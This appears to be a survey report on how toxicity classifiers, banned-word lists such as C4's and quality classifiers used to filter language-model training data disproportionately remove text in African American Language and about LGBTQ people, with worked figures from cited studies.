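Dorn and colleagues tested two toxicity classifiers, Perspective and Detoxify, and three language models, including GPT-3.5. Of the sentences that the language models flagged, the annotators considered only 18% to 24% harmful if the author belonged to the group. Telling the models that the author did belong helped somewhat, and adding four worked examples with explanations raised the best figure to 40%. The two classifiers also missed more than half of the sentences that the annotators considered harmful from an outsider. The language models' scores depended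 heavily on the slur itself. The choice of slur accounted for at least 19% of the variation in their scores when they had no other information, but no more than 5% of the variation in the annotators' judgements.

The researchers chose tweets that Detoxify had scored as highly toxic, so the error rates are much higher than they would be for gender-queer authors' posts in general. The language models are also now old, although Chance and Chang's 2026 tests again found poor agreement with community members about reclaimed slurs.

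### From a rater's answer to a missing page

Workers' judgments of tweets can also affect which web pages a model learns from, if a developer deletes the pages flagged by a detector based on those judgments. HateSonar, a hate-speech detector, came out of the same project as the first collection of tweets. In *What's in the Box?*, Luccioni and Viviano (2021) ran it on 5.8 million pages from Common Crawl, and it flagged 4.0% of them. They wanted to measure how much hate the crawl contained and did not examine the dialect of the flagged pages.

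If two workers out of three call a tweet offensive, its label is "offensive", with no record of the disagreement. A classifier learns which words tend to accompany that label. Developers then run the classifier on recipes, song lyrics and forum threads that the raters never saw, and remove every page that scores above a threshold they choose, however narrowly. The 2026 audit by Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues indicates that filters still remove harmless text unevenly.

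The effect on a corpus can look smaller than it is. Suppose a corpus has 10,000 harmless documents, 5% of them in dialect B, and a filter removes 15% of the documents in B and 5% of the rest.

| | Dialect B | All other documents | B's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before filtering | 500 | 9,500 | 5.0% |
| Wrongly removed | 75 | 475 | 13.6% |
| After filtering | 425 | 9,025 | 4.5% |

B's share of the corpus falls only from 5% to 4.5%, although its writers lose harmless documents at three times the rate of everyone else. The drop is small because the share depends on how much text survives, and 85% of B's survives compared with 95% of the rest. A developer who compared the corpus before and after filtering might conclude that the filter was nearly neutral. Reading a sample of the wrongly removed documents might not reveal the disparity either, because 86% of them are not in B.

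Using several filters in a row removes more harmless documents. If documents had to pass three filters with these error rates, and the filters made mistakes independently, B would lose 39% of its harmless documents and the others 14%. B's share would then be 3.6%. In practice, filters probably make many of the same mistakes, so the loss would be smaller.

### What detoxifying does to a model

Detoxifying a language model means trying to make it less offensive. Developers can do this by filtering the training text or by changing the model after training.

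In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) tested the filtering of training text by training one model on C4 and others on versions of C4 without the documents above a given Perspective score. These scores estimate the probability that people would find a text toxic. The strictest threshold, 0.05, left only 22% of the documents.

Human raters agreed that the filtered models wrote less toxic text. But filtering also made the models worse at predicting text, and more so for AAL tweets than for white-aligned ones. The unfiltered model was already worse at predicting AAL tweets. On the penalty used in the nurse example, where higher is worse, it scored 5.53 on AAL tweets and 4.77 on white-aligned ones.

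Filtering also created new skews. The unfiltered model predicted Wikipedia sentences about male and female actors almost equally well, with penalties of 3.412 and 3.414, but the filtered models did worse on the sentences about women. Sentences about Hispanic Americans had been the easiest to predict of those about any ethnic group, but their penalty rose the most after filtering. The smaller amount of training text may explain some of the difference between groups, since the rarest kinds of writing had the fewest examples to lose. But the models differed mainly in their filters, so the comparison does link the new gaps to filtering.

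Perspective then overestimated the toxicity that remained. Welbl and colleagues had the most strictly filtered model continue each tweet 25 times. Perspective scored at least one continuation as toxic for 22% of AAL tweets and 14% of white-aligned tweets. Human raters who read 100 continuations for each dialect found very little toxicity in either. Most of the high-scoring text from heavily detoxified models was harmless, and much of it merely mentioned an identity, often with the word "gay". A developer who relied on Perspective's scores would see a reason to filter even more strictly.

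A small average penalty can also conceal a large bias. Welbl and colleagues prove this for filters that screen a model's output rather than its training text. If the filter accepts at least a fraction ε of the model's texts on any subject, the penalty per token for a text of n tokens can rise by at most

−(1/n) ln ε

A filter that rejected 99% of 100-token texts about women would therefore add at most 0.046 to the penalty, even though the model could hardly ever write about women.

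In *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) tested four ways to detoxify GPT-2 after it had been trained: training it further on harmless comments, steering its word choices with a classifier, steering them with a second language model, and picking the least toxic of ten outputs. They then measured perplexity, the exponential of the average penalty. A model with a perplexity of 20 is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens.

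Steering with a classifier multiplied GPT-2's perplexity by 2.1 on harmless white-aligned tweets and by 4.3 on harmless tweets that mentioned minorities. Before any detoxification, its perplexity was about three times as high on AAL tweets as on the same tweets in white-aligned English. This gap widened steadily as the steering grew stronger, and the ratio reached nearly 400 in the extreme case, with the second language model at the strongest setting tested. Crowd workers who compared the detoxified continuations with GPT-2's original ones also found that quality fell more when the prompt was in AAL.

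Xu and colleagues blame the labels. Comments labelled toxic contain a disproportionate amount of AAL and many mentions of minorities, partly because raters misjudge the dialect and partly because much real abuse is about minorities. When a method pushes the model away from toxic comments, it also pushes the model away from AAL and mentions of minorities. This is plausible, but the detoxification methods were trained on website comments and tested on tweets, and AAL tweets may resemble those comments less than white-aligned tweets do. Repeating the experiment with corrected labels would help separate the two explanations.

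Researchers have also tried to repair the classifier. *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2020) describes adversarial training, in which a second program is trained to detect AAL from the classifier's internal representation of a text, while the classifier is trained to prevent this. In 2021, Xu and colleagues considered such methods promising but far from perfect.

### The case for filtering and its costs

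Developers have good reason to filter. Luccioni and Viviano also ran two detectors besides HateSonar, which flagged 5.2% and 6.4% of their sample. The flagged pages included racist conspiracy theories and sexual material about violence against particular ethnic groups. Models learn from such text. Welbl and colleagues report that 4.3% of the documents in GPT-2's training text were toxic by Perspective's scores, compared with 0.6% in C4. In 25 attempts without a prompt, GPT-2 was twice as likely as the model they trained on C4 to write at least one toxic text.

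In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on text filtered at several Perspective thresholds, then gave each model the same further training for each test. Models trained on more strictly filtered text wrote less toxic text but were also worse at recognising toxicity, which matters if a company wants to use them for moderation. The models best at recognising toxic text were trained on data from an inverse filter, which removes the least toxic documents.

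The strictest filter, which kept 61% of C4, also lowered average performance on question answering by 2.7%. Longpre and colleagues suggest that having less text may explain this, but that can't be the whole explanation, because a quality filter that kept only 46% of C4 raised performance slightly. The models are small by today's standards and were not tested on how well they handled dialects.

Toxic text in training may matter less if developers can correct the model afterwards. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, tested this by adding posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse, to a fixed amount of C4. They trained billion-parameter models on mixtures containing up to 25% 4chan, then tried several ways of correcting them. One was steering, which shifts the model's internal activity away from a direction associated with toxicity. Another was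 direct preference optimisation (DPO), a way of training the model on raters' choices between answers. The table gives the average toxicity, from 0 to 100, of the models' continuations for one of two sets of prompts.

| Correction | C4 only | With 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Instruction to be respectful | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Training on example answers | 39.3 | 37.6 |
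| DPO | 38.9 | 27.5 |

The 4chan posts made the uncorrected model more toxic, but every correction then worked better than it did on the model trained only on C4. Weak steering barely affected the model's ability to predict ordinary text. Stronger steering reduced toxicity further but harmed prediction more. When 4chan made up more than 10% of the training text, the steered models became more toxic again, though they were still less toxic than the steered C4 model.

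Li and colleagues explain the result by how models store concepts. A model represents each concept as a direction in its internal numbers, and some directions overlap because there are more concepts than dimensions. For a concept with direction vᵢ of length 1, the researchers measure overlap as the largest value of |vᵢ · vⱼ| over all other concepts j, which is 0 if the concept is entirely separate and 1 if it coincides with another. In a tiny artificial model, a rare pattern overlapped heavily with others, but less so as they added examples of it. If toxicity is rare in the training text, pushing the model away from it may therefore disturb unrelated abilities.

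The study used Perspective to score toxicity, so its results may reflect that classifier's mistakes about dialect. It also added abusive posts rather than restoring harmless AAL that a filter had removed, and did not report how well the corrected models handled AAL. Still, the study weakens the argument for very strict filtering thresholds, which put harmless dialect text at the greatest risk of removal. Leaving more of the correction until after training is also risky, because methods such as DPO depend on preference ratings, which can also disfavour AAL.

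## Banned-word lists that remove minority speech (from 2021)

A list of banned words is the simplest filter a developer can apply to a corpus. Nobody has to label posts or train a classifier, and checking billions of pages for a few hundred words takes little computing power. Lists are also easy to study, because anyone with the list and the original text can see exactly what it removes. Most of the evidence concerns the C4 corpus.

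### C4's rules and a list made for a search box

*Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (Raffel, Shazeer and colleagues, 2019) introduced C4, a dataset built to train T5, a model that handles tasks such as translation and summarisation by turning one text into another. Raffel and colleagues started with the April 2019 web crawl, which was mostly menus, error messages, gibberish and other text that is not natural language. They kept only lines that had at least three words and ended in a full stop, question mark, exclamation mark or closing quotation mark. They dropped pages that had fewer than five sentences, contained a curly bracket (a sign of program code) or the placeholder text "lorem ipsum", or were not classed as English with at least 99% probability by a language identifier. When the same three-sentence passage occurred more than once,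 they kept one copy. They also removed every page that contained any word on a public list of "bad words".

They used the list because they thought that offensive language, like placeholder text and source code, was unlikely to help with the tasks they planned to test. That is plausible for pornography, but less so for medical advice and court reports, which sometimes contain words on the list and which people also want a model to translate and summarise.

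Shutterstock, a company that sells stock photographs, created the list, *Our List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, and Otherwise Bad Words* (2012), to keep certain words out of its search suggestions and recommendations. To choose the words, the company asked, "What wouldn't we want to suggest that people look at?" It acknowledged that the answer is subjective and varies between cultures, and it invited the public to add words. Knowing Machines' *9 Ways To See A Dataset* reports that the list has over 400 words and exists in 28 languages, including Klingon.

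A banned-word list written for a search box can be far too broad for filtering a corpus. A company choosing words for a search box has little reason to worry about harmless uses, because a user who isn't shown "nude" as a suggestion can just type a few more letters. A corpus filter that finds "nude" removes the whole page from the model's training text.

### What the list took out of C4

Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, recovered the text that the word list alone had removed from C4. They compared a version of C4 filtered with every rule to one filtered with every rule except the word list.

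| Version | Documents | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| All pages identified as English | 1.1 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| Every rule except the word list | 395 million | 198 billion |
| C4 | 365 million | 156 billion |

The list removed about 30 million documents. These made up 8% of the documents that had passed the other rules but 21% of the text, because they averaged about 1,400 tokens and the remaining documents about 430. The other rules removed around 700 million documents and may also have skewed the data, since song lyrics and casual posts often lack the punctuation that C4 required, but the study examined only the word list.

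To find out what the removed documents were about, Dodge and colleagues had a program sort a random 100,000 of them into 50 clusters by vocabulary. Sixteen clusters, containing 31% of the documents, were largely sexual. Others concerned medicine, law, politics, religion, gaming and infant care. The list therefore removed much more than pornography. The other 69% of the documents were not all removed by mistake, though, because some were hate speech and a cluster with a harmless theme can still include offensive pages.

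The researchers then looked for mentions of gender, sexual orientation, race and religion. For each of 22 search patterns, they calculated the pointwise mutual information between the mention and removal by the list:

log (share removed among documents with the mention ÷ share removed among all documents)

If the list removed 30% of the documents containing a given word and 8% of all documents, the value would be about 1.3 using natural logarithms. A value of zero would mean the word made no difference. The highest values were for "lesbian", "gay", "bisexual", "homosexual" and "heterosexual". The high value for "heterosexual" suggests that the list tends to remove discussion of sexual orientation in general, although gay and bisexual people probably mention their orientation more often than heterosexual people do.

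A high value could just mean that many pages with these words are pornographic. Dodge and colleagues read a sample of 50 removed documents and judged that 22% of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" were neither offensive nor sexual. Several were about same-sex marriage or dating. So most of the removed documents in the sample were the kind the list was meant to remove, but a substantial minority were not. With so few documents, either percentage could easily be off by ten points.

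Each document was assigned to its most probable variety of English using the 2016 dialect model by Blodgett, Green and O'Connor. The banned-word list removed 42% of documents in African American Language (AAL) and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6.2% in white-aligned English and 7.2% in a residual category. Of the documents left in C4, 97.8% were white-aligned.

The 42% figure is less reliable than it looks. The dialect model learned from tweets, and when native speakers later read C4 texts that it had classed as AAL, they recognised the dialect in fewer than half. The measurement is also partly circular, because the model infers dialect from words, and some words that are common in AAL tweets are on the banned-word list. A page containing one of them is more likely to be classed as AAL and is certain to be removed. Masking the listed words before estimating the dialect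 would show how much of the gap this overlap explains, though the effect would have to be large to account for a sevenfold difference.

These rates imply that the list removed roughly 185,000 AAL documents and more than 20 million white-aligned ones, so a sample of the removed pages could again fail to show the disparity.

### One word, several meanings

In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2026) ran the same list on newer web text, where it most often matched "dick", "sex", "porn", "ass" and "nude". Only "porn" reliably indicates pornography, and even that word appears in news reports and advice to parents. "Dick" is also a man's name, "nude" is a lipstick colour, and sex-education pages need the word "sex". A page about same-sex marriage may also match if the program treats the hyphen as a break between words.

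Banning "ass" is a particular problem for speakers of AAL, who often use the word harmlessly. If someone in the car-repair thread replied that a garage had "charged his ass double", C4's rule would delete the whole page, including the post about the cousin who fixes transmissions, even though that post contains no listed word.

Editing the list would save the lipstick pages but would not solve the problem of reclaimed speech. C4's list includes a form of the n-word that many Black speakers use among themselves. Keeping it on the list removes their conversations, but taking it off lets in some abuse. Gender-queer annotators in Dorn and colleagues' study judged that the same sentence can be harmless from a member of the group and harmful from an outsider, but a program that only matches words treats both cases the same way.

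A list also fails to remove prejudice expressed in ordinary words. Dodge and colleagues tested UnifiedQA, a version of T5 further trained to answer questions, on 294,000 questions that named two people of different ethnicities and gave no evidence for choosing between them. One asked whether an Arab or a Jewish woman was a bad driver. The model associated "Jewish" with the favourable answer 67.1% of the time and "Arab" 37.0%. In C4, 73.2% of the emotionally charged words in paragraphs mentioning "Jewish" were positive, against 65.7% for "Arab". This is a correlation, and two other ways of scoring the words gave gaps of only 1.4 and 2.0 percentage points. Still, a model trained on text without any of the listed words gave strongly prejudiced answers.

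The list also affected how T5 splits words into tokens. T5's developers built its vocabulary from the cleaned text, in which "sex" never appeared, so the model represents the word as two tokens, "s" and "ex".

### Small differences in wording, large differences in removal

Deleting a whole page for one word greatly magnifies small differences in how people write. Suppose each word in a document has probability p of being on the list, independently of the others. A document of n words survives only if none of them is listed, so the probability of losing it is

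1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

The table gives this probability for writers who use a listed word once every 5,000 words and for those who do so once every 1,000.

| Length of document | p = 0.0002 | p = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 words | 2.0% | 9.5% |
| 500 words | 9.5% | 39% |
| 1,500 words | 26% | 78% |
| 5,000 words | 63% | 99% |

When documents are 500 words long, the second group loses 39% of them, although only one in every 1,000 words it writes is on the list. For documents of that length, the removal rates in C4 would correspond by this formula to about one listed word in 900 for AAL and about one in 7,800 for white-aligned English.

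In real text, listed words cluster, with dozens on a pornographic page and none on most others, so the filter removes fewer pages than the formula predicts from the words' overall frequency. AAL and white-aligned documents may also differ in length. But the formula correctly predicts that long documents are more likely to be removed, which fits the finding that the documents removed from C4 were about three times as long as the rest. Long forum threads are especially likely to be removed, because the filter discards everyone's posts if one member swears.

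Deleting only the sentences that contain a banned word would remove much less text. If each word has a 0.001 chance of being on the list, this would delete about 2% of 20-word sentences, whereas deleting whole documents would remove 39% of 500-word documents. C4's developers did something similar with the word "Javascript", which often appears in technical warnings, by deleting the line and keeping the rest of the page. But sentence-level deletion would leave most of a pornographic page in the corpus.

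### Whom the filtered sentences mention

Besides the words a writer uses, the people a page is about are a source of skew. Stranisci and Hardmeier measured this second source using five samples of about 103,000 English pages each from an August 2024 crawl. A program found people's names and looked them up in Wikidata, a public database, to get their gender and origin. The researchers compared Western people with "post-colonial" people, a group that included ethnic minorities in Western countries. They then applied seven filters. The table gives the percentage of mentions that each list or toxicity classifier would remove.

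| Filter | Western men | Western women | Post-colonial men | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4's list | 2.3 | 4.2 | 1.6 | 3.0 |
| Hatebase list | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Perspective | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| Classifier used for the Dolma corpus | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| profanity-check | 0.21 | 0.89 | 0.22 | 0.52 |

C4's list removed text about women at nearly twice the rate of text about men. It removed text about post-colonial people at a lower rate than text about Western people of the same gender. This is consistent with the finding about dialect, because newspapers write about African Americans mostly in White Mainstream English.

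Much of the gender gap in removals probably comes from pornography. Among the Western women whose mentions the lists and toxicity classifiers removed, the most common occupation was pornographic actor, which was not among the five most common before filtering. For post-colonial women, "model" rose in the same way. The results therefore do not show that the filters remove mentions of female politicians or scientists at a higher rate than mentions of their male colleagues.

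Filtering also has little effect on the overall balance. Women made up 21.5% of the mentions before filtering and would make up 21.2% after C4's list was applied. Most of the imbalance existed before filtering, although the method exaggerates it because Wikidata has more entries for men and for Westerners. The test understates the damage in one respect, because it removed single sentences, while C4's rule removes whole pages.

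The Hatebase list, a collection of slurs that Davidson and colleagues had refined for their work on hate speech, matched fewer sentences, but its five most frequent matches included the ordinary phrases "married to" and "of white". They also included "slave", which any history of slavery would contain, and "dykes", which some lesbians have reclaimed.

Quality filters could not replace either the word lists or the toxicity classifiers. Of the two quality filters tested, one kept pages that resembled Wikipedia and the other kept pages that resembled those linked from Reddit. Both removed more men than women, and both were more likely to keep sentences that the lists and classifiers had flagged than sentences in general. The Reddit-based filter kept 69% of the flagged sentences, compared with 55% of all sentences.

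### Transgender and Central American mentions

In June 2026, Stranisci and colleagues extended this work to transgender people and world regions, and compared training filters with three guardrails: Meta's Llama Guard, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard and the academic MD-Judge. The table gives the percentage of sentences that C4's list and each guardrail flagged.

| Sentences mentioning | C4's list | Llama Guard | MD-Judge | Qwen3Guard |
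|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cisgender people | 48.5 | 21.5 | 33.0 | 43.6 |
| Transgender people | 76.8 | 38.1 | 48.1 | 68.3 |
| Men | 47.3 | 19.4 | 31.3 | 42.1 |
| Women | 61.4 | 30.1 | 43.3 | 56.5 |
| Western Europe | 46.4 | 6.5 | 26.9 | 37.9 |
| Central America | 99.3 | 95.9 | 65.9 | 98.7 |

The other three filters did not show this pattern for transgender people. Hatebase flagged 3.5% of the sentences about them and 5.7% of those about cisgender people, and the Dolma classifier flagged 20.5% and 23.0%, respectively. HateBERT, a model trained on posts from banned Reddit forums, flagged almost nothing in either group. The skew therefore seems to come from the sexual vocabulary that C4's list targets rather than from filtering in general.

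The study calculated these percentages only on sentences that at least one of the four filters had flagged, so they can differ between groups even when a filter flags the same share of sentences about each group. Suppose C4's list flags 48 of 1,000 sentences about each of two groups. If the other filters flag 52 more sentences about the first group and 15 more about the second, the list accounts for 48% of the first group's flagged sentences and 76% of the second's. The guardrails' rates could differ for the same reason, if they react strongly to sexual words and one group's flagged sentences contain more of them.

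The published rates also don't fit the sample, which is described as containing only sentences that at least one of the four filters flagged. If that were so, the four rates for any group would add up to at least 100%. They total 100.9% for transgender people but only 77.3% for cisgender people, so apparently no filter flagged at least 22.7% of the sentences about cisgender people. Leaving those sentences out would raise the list's rate for cisgender people to at least 63% and shrink the gap between the two groups from 28 percentage points to 14 or less. The figures for men and women have the same problem. A clean comparison would use all sentences about each group, flagged or not.

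Repeated text is an obvious possible explanation for the extreme rates for Central America, which includes Mexico in the United Nations classification the study uses. Varied writing about a whole region would be unlikely to contain a sexual word 99.3% of the time and almost never contain a slur. Hundreds of near-identical sentences from a few pornographic or escort sites could produce this pattern. Stranisci and colleagues do not report removing duplicates, and they calculate the margins of error for these rates as if every sentence were independent. Their results neither confirm nor rule out this explanation. The Central American figures are poor evidence of bias against the region until someone counts how many distinct pages and sites the sentences came from.

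The guardrails agreed with C4's list (0.25 to 0.50, corrected for chance) more than with the other filters. The list could therefore remove a sentence about a transgender woman that contains a sexual word from the training text, and a guardrail could block the same sentence if a user typed it years later. The guardrails also checked for content that the filters ignore. They flagged between 1.5% and 4.2% of the sentences that no filter had flagged, and more than two-thirds of Llama Guard's flags on these sentences were for intellectual property or privacy. As with WildGuard, isolated sentences are not quite a fair test.

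### What the student raters would keep

Two linguistics students read 500 of the sentences and said whether they would remove each one. They would have kept 88.5% of those the filters had flagged and 91.3% of those the guardrails had flagged. They would have kept one flagged sentence, apparently from a review, that praised the characters of "a blonde baby dyke" and an African American drag queen. Another sentence, flagged by the Dolma classifier, described how clinicians examine a wart.

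These percentages can't be read as error rates for ordinary web text, because the researchers deliberately chose many sentences on which filters and guardrails disagreed, and at least one system must be wrong about each of those. The students gave the same answer 85% of the time, but they usually answered "keep", so they would have agreed about 72% of the time by chance. Corrected for chance, their agreement was only moderate, at 0.46.

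The students may also have kept more text because they were asked what harm could follow from removing a sentence as well as from keeping it, instead of simply whether it was toxic. Some of their answers are debatable. Their reasons for keeping text included the visibility of sex workers, and one of the examples is an advertisement for "call girls in Hyderabad", which a developer could reasonably remove as spam. But the reasons they gave most often were that a sentence contained practical information or expressed a political viewpoint. Their judgements support the narrower claim that filters remove a good deal of text that thoughtful readers find useful.

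### Which corpora still use word lists

It is hard to tell how common such lists are today. Stranisci and Hardmeier's survey of 55 technical reports classifies the filtering for C4, Falcon and Google's Gemma as rule-based, but that category also includes hand-written rules other than word lists. The Gemma report mentions only "heuristics and model-based classifiers", so Google may not have used a word list. The reports for ten other models or model families, including GPT-4, Claude and DeepSeek-V3, mention no filter for harmful text. EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance*, a study of filtering out dangerous knowledge, found that developers who mention safety filtering do not describe their methods or how much they remove.

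For *Fietje* (2024), an open Dutch model, the developer dropped every document containing a listed word and acknowledged that the list was strict and included ambiguous words. "Zak", for example, can be an insult but also means "bag". The list also contains "flikker", a slur for gay men, and "idioot", so it would remove a page about Dostoevsky's *De idioot*. The developer accepted these losses because the model had already learned from other text and needed only a smaller, high-quality supplement. The developer plans to use other measures, such as classifiers, for later versions.

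C4 also remains in use. Li, Chen and colleagues trained their models on it in 2025, so the 2012 list had already filtered their "clean" text. The list has changed little, although Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, records an update in August 2024. The blog post *Negative words can be harmful* calls the list outdated and urges researchers to stop using it, but acknowledges that word lists are convenient for corpora of trillions of tokens.

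Dodge and colleagues recommended against using banned-word lists to filter web text. A less drastic option is to use the list to select pages for a second check. Pages without a listed word stay in the corpus, and the rest go to a classifier that considers context. Most pages need only the word check, which takes little compute, and a sex-education page might be kept. Whether a page in AAL is kept would depend on the classifier, and classifiers trained on crowd workers' labels often misclassify the dialect as abuse.

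## Quality classifiers and whose writing they keep (from 2022)

A quality classifier scores documents by how closely they resemble text chosen as good, so it can reject a page that contains no offensive words. For most of these filters, nobody labels individual pages, so no rater can mistake a dialect for abuse. Somebody still has to choose the good text, however. OpenAI did so for GPT-3 in 2020, and in 2022 researchers began to measure whose writing that choice favours.

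### How GPT-3's filter worked

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, describes in an appendix how OpenAI's developers trained a classifier to score web pages. They used WebText (the Reddit-linked pages used to train GPT-2), Wikipedia and a set of books as examples of good text, and unfiltered Common Crawl pages for comparison. A program counted the words in each document, and logistic regression, a standard statistical method, learned how strongly each word suggested that a document came from the good collection. The classifier combined these weights to give every new page a score between 0 and 1, the estimated probability that it belonged with the good text. Because it used only word counts, it could not check whether a page was true.

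The developers wanted to keep a few pages unlike the reference texts, so they did not use a fixed cut-off. For each page, they drew a random number from a Pareto distribution, which produces many small numbers and a few large ones, and kept the page if the number was greater than 1 minus its score. The function they used gives a number above x with probability (1 + x)^−α. They set α to 9, so a page with score s survived with probability

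(2 − s)⁻⁹

A perfect classifier would score a document as its probability in the reference texts divided by the sum of its probabilities in the reference texts and in the crawl (Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues, *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, 2025). The table puts that score into the survival formula. The last column uses α = 3, the milder setting that *The Pile* (2021) reports for the crawled part of its corpus.

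| Frequency in reference texts compared with the crawl | Score | Kept, α = 9 | Kept, α = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten times as common | 0.91 | 46% | 77% |
| Equally common | 0.50 | 2.6% | 30% |
| A tenth as common | 0.09 | 0.3% | 14% |
| Absent | 0 | 0.2% | 12.5% |

If a kind of writing is a tenth as common in the reference texts (Wikipedia, books and Reddit-linked pages) as in the crawl, GPT-3's filter keeps it about one-ninth as often as writing that is equally common in both. If African American Language (AAL) is that underrepresented, the filter would remove nearly all of it, even though nobody had judged the dialect to be bad.

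Filtering and removing duplicates cut 45 terabytes of compressed text to 570 gigabytes. The reference texts also had an advantage during training, because the developers used the expanded WebText 2.9 times over but less than half of the filtered crawl. A sentence from a Reddit-linked page therefore had almost seven times the weight of one from an ordinary page that had passed the filter. The developers reported that filtering made the model better at predicting a range of other texts.

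### Which school newspapers score higher

Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022), in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, rebuilt OpenAI's quality filter from its description, using public substitutes for the company's collections of web pages and books. They ran their copy on 910,000 articles from the websites of 1,410 US high school newspapers. The articles are all in one genre, and each school's location links its articles to census data about people living nearby.

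Articles from larger schools and from urban, wealthier and better-educated areas scored higher. The researchers estimated the effect of each factor while holding the others constant. The table applies their estimates to two invented schools, one in a prosperous city and one in a poor rural county.

| How the city school differs | Points added to its average score (out of 100) |
|---|---|
| County entirely urban instead of entirely rural | 6.9 |
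| 60% of adults have degrees instead of 15% | 2.7 |
| Homes worth eight times as much | 3.0 |
| Eight times as many students | 1.8 |

The total is about 14 points. Under GPT-3's rule, raising an article's score by that much, from 0.25 to 0.39, would roughly double its chance of being kept, from 0.65% to 1.4%.

However, the measured factors explain only 14% of the variation between schools, and subject matter may account for some of their effect. In a separate analysis of 10,000 opinion pieces, articles about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than articles about food, and sports articles scored 25 points higher. Articles that used "I", "we" or "you" scored about 5 points lower, and articles twice as long scored 9 points higher. The comparison of schools did not control for topic, so rural students may score lower because of how they write, or because they write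 more about school events and less about elections. The sample includes only schools that used one company's website template.

Gururangan and colleagues then compared the filter with three human measures of quality. News articles from outlets that fact-checkers rated as unreliable scored about as high as those from reliable outlets. The filter's scores for 12,100 essays from an English proficiency exam had a correlation of only 0.12 with the examiners' marks, and depended far more on the essay question. Essays about whether advertisements make products seem better than they are scored about 70 points higher than essays about whether it is best to travel in a group, a question that invites personal stories. The filter also scored Pulitzer Prize-winning poetry and plays lower than fan fiction.

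Given these results, a developer can't defend the loss of rural students' articles by saying that the filter selects for quality, if quality means accuracy or good writing. The results don't show that the filter failed at its intended job, because OpenAI hadn't designed it to check facts or judge poetry.

### Authors who describe themselves

Websites often have a page about the person or organisation behind them. In *AboutMe*, Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) used these pages to identify the occupations, interests and countries of the people and organisations behind 10.3 million English-language sites. They ran another page from each site through ten filters, including copies of those used for GPT-3, the Pile and Meta's LLaMA.

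For most of the filters, they simulated a strict rule that kept only the top tenth of pages and a lenient one that removed only the bottom tenth. If a filter ignored occupation, each rate in the table would be about 10%.

| Reference texts | A favoured occupation (kept by the strict rule) | A disfavoured occupation (removed by the lenient rule) |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia, Reddit-linked pages and books | Correspondent, 38% | Home inspector, 33% |
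| Reddit-linked pages | Game developer, 43% | Home inspector, 31% |
| Pages cited by Wikipedia | Correspondent, 32% | Quilter, 25% |
| Wikipedia | Composer, 31% | Wedding planner, 21% |

The preferences largely match the subjects of the reference texts. Reddit users link to many news and software pages, and Wikipedia covers music and science well. All the model-based quality filters also gave slightly lower scores to pages by people in less prestigious occupations. When people in a disfavoured occupation used more of their trade's vocabulary, their pages scored no higher, or even lower. A forum thread about transmission parts could therefore score lower because of its subject as well as its dialect, although the study does not report a figure for mechanics.

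The type of program used as a filter also affects how it ranks topics. *CCNet* (2019) introduced a filter that scores a page by how well a small language model trained on Wikipedia predicts it. Lucy and colleagues found that this filter ranked topics quite differently from a classifier that also used Wikipedia as its example of good text, with a correlation of 0.38.

Every filter favoured individuals over organisations, although the researchers had predicted the opposite because organisations can afford editors. Many of the organisations' pages were short product listings. When the researchers compared sites on the same topic, individuals still scored higher with every filter except the one based on pages cited by Wikipedia.

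Region mattered most for language identification. CLD2, the identifier used for the Pile, was 2.4 times as likely to remove a page associated with Eastern Asia as one associated with Northern Europe. Nearly 30% of the East Asian sites belonged to a single low-scoring group about product quality and equipment, which explains some of the gap. But all four language identifiers still gave Asian sites the lowest scores after the researchers accounted for topic and length. Some of these pages contained text in two languages. On others, the identifiers misclassified English paragraphs that had many names of local people, places and products. A country's wealth had no significant relationship with its scores.

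These figures probably understate the problem, because every page in the study had already passed one English filter. The researchers tested each filter separately, although developers use several in a row. They also did not try to infer the race or dialect of the people who wrote the pages.

### African American Language in twelve corpora

Deas and colleagues examined dialect directly by running the 2016 dialect model by Blodgett, Green and O'Connor on 12 corpora and counting the documents for which African American Language (AAL) was the most likely label. The table lists seven of the corpora.

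| Corpus | Documents labelled AAL |
|---|---|
| RedPajama-v2 | 0.18% |
| RefinedWeb | 0.12% |
| Dolma | 0.12% |
| C4 | 0.07% |
| FineWeb | 0.03% |
| DCLM-Baseline | 0.01% |
| FineWeb-Edu | 0.0009% |

The share is 200 times as high in RedPajama-v2, which has had little filtering, as in FineWeb-Edu, which keeps only pages that a classifier rates as educational. This comparison is rough, because the two corpora come from different selections of web pages and the RedPajama-v2 estimate has a margin of error of half its size. FineWeb is a better reference, because the developers filtered it to make FineWeb-Edu. The share in FineWeb is about 30 times that in FineWeb-Edu.

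For C4, the researchers could isolate the effect of one filter, the banned-word list.

| | Documents labelled AAL | All documents |
|---|---|---|
| Without the word list | 447,032 | 395 million |
| With the word list | 280,604 | 365 million |
| Removed | 166,428 (37%) | 30 million (7.6%) |

The list therefore removed documents labelled AAL at almost five times the overall rate. Dodge and colleagues had reported a similar removal rate for AAL documents, 42%, but they used the same dialect model, so their study is not independent confirmation.

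That model is the main weakness of this evidence. Deas and colleagues asked three native speakers of AAL to read a sample of the C4 texts that the model had labelled as AAL. The table gives the percentage of those texts in which the speakers found features of the dialect.

| Model's probability of AAL | Documents in C4 | AAL features found |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 0.6 | 41,930 | 44.7% |
| 0.6 to 0.7 | 12,913 | 36.3% |
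| 0.7 to 0.8 | 4,319 | 36.7% |
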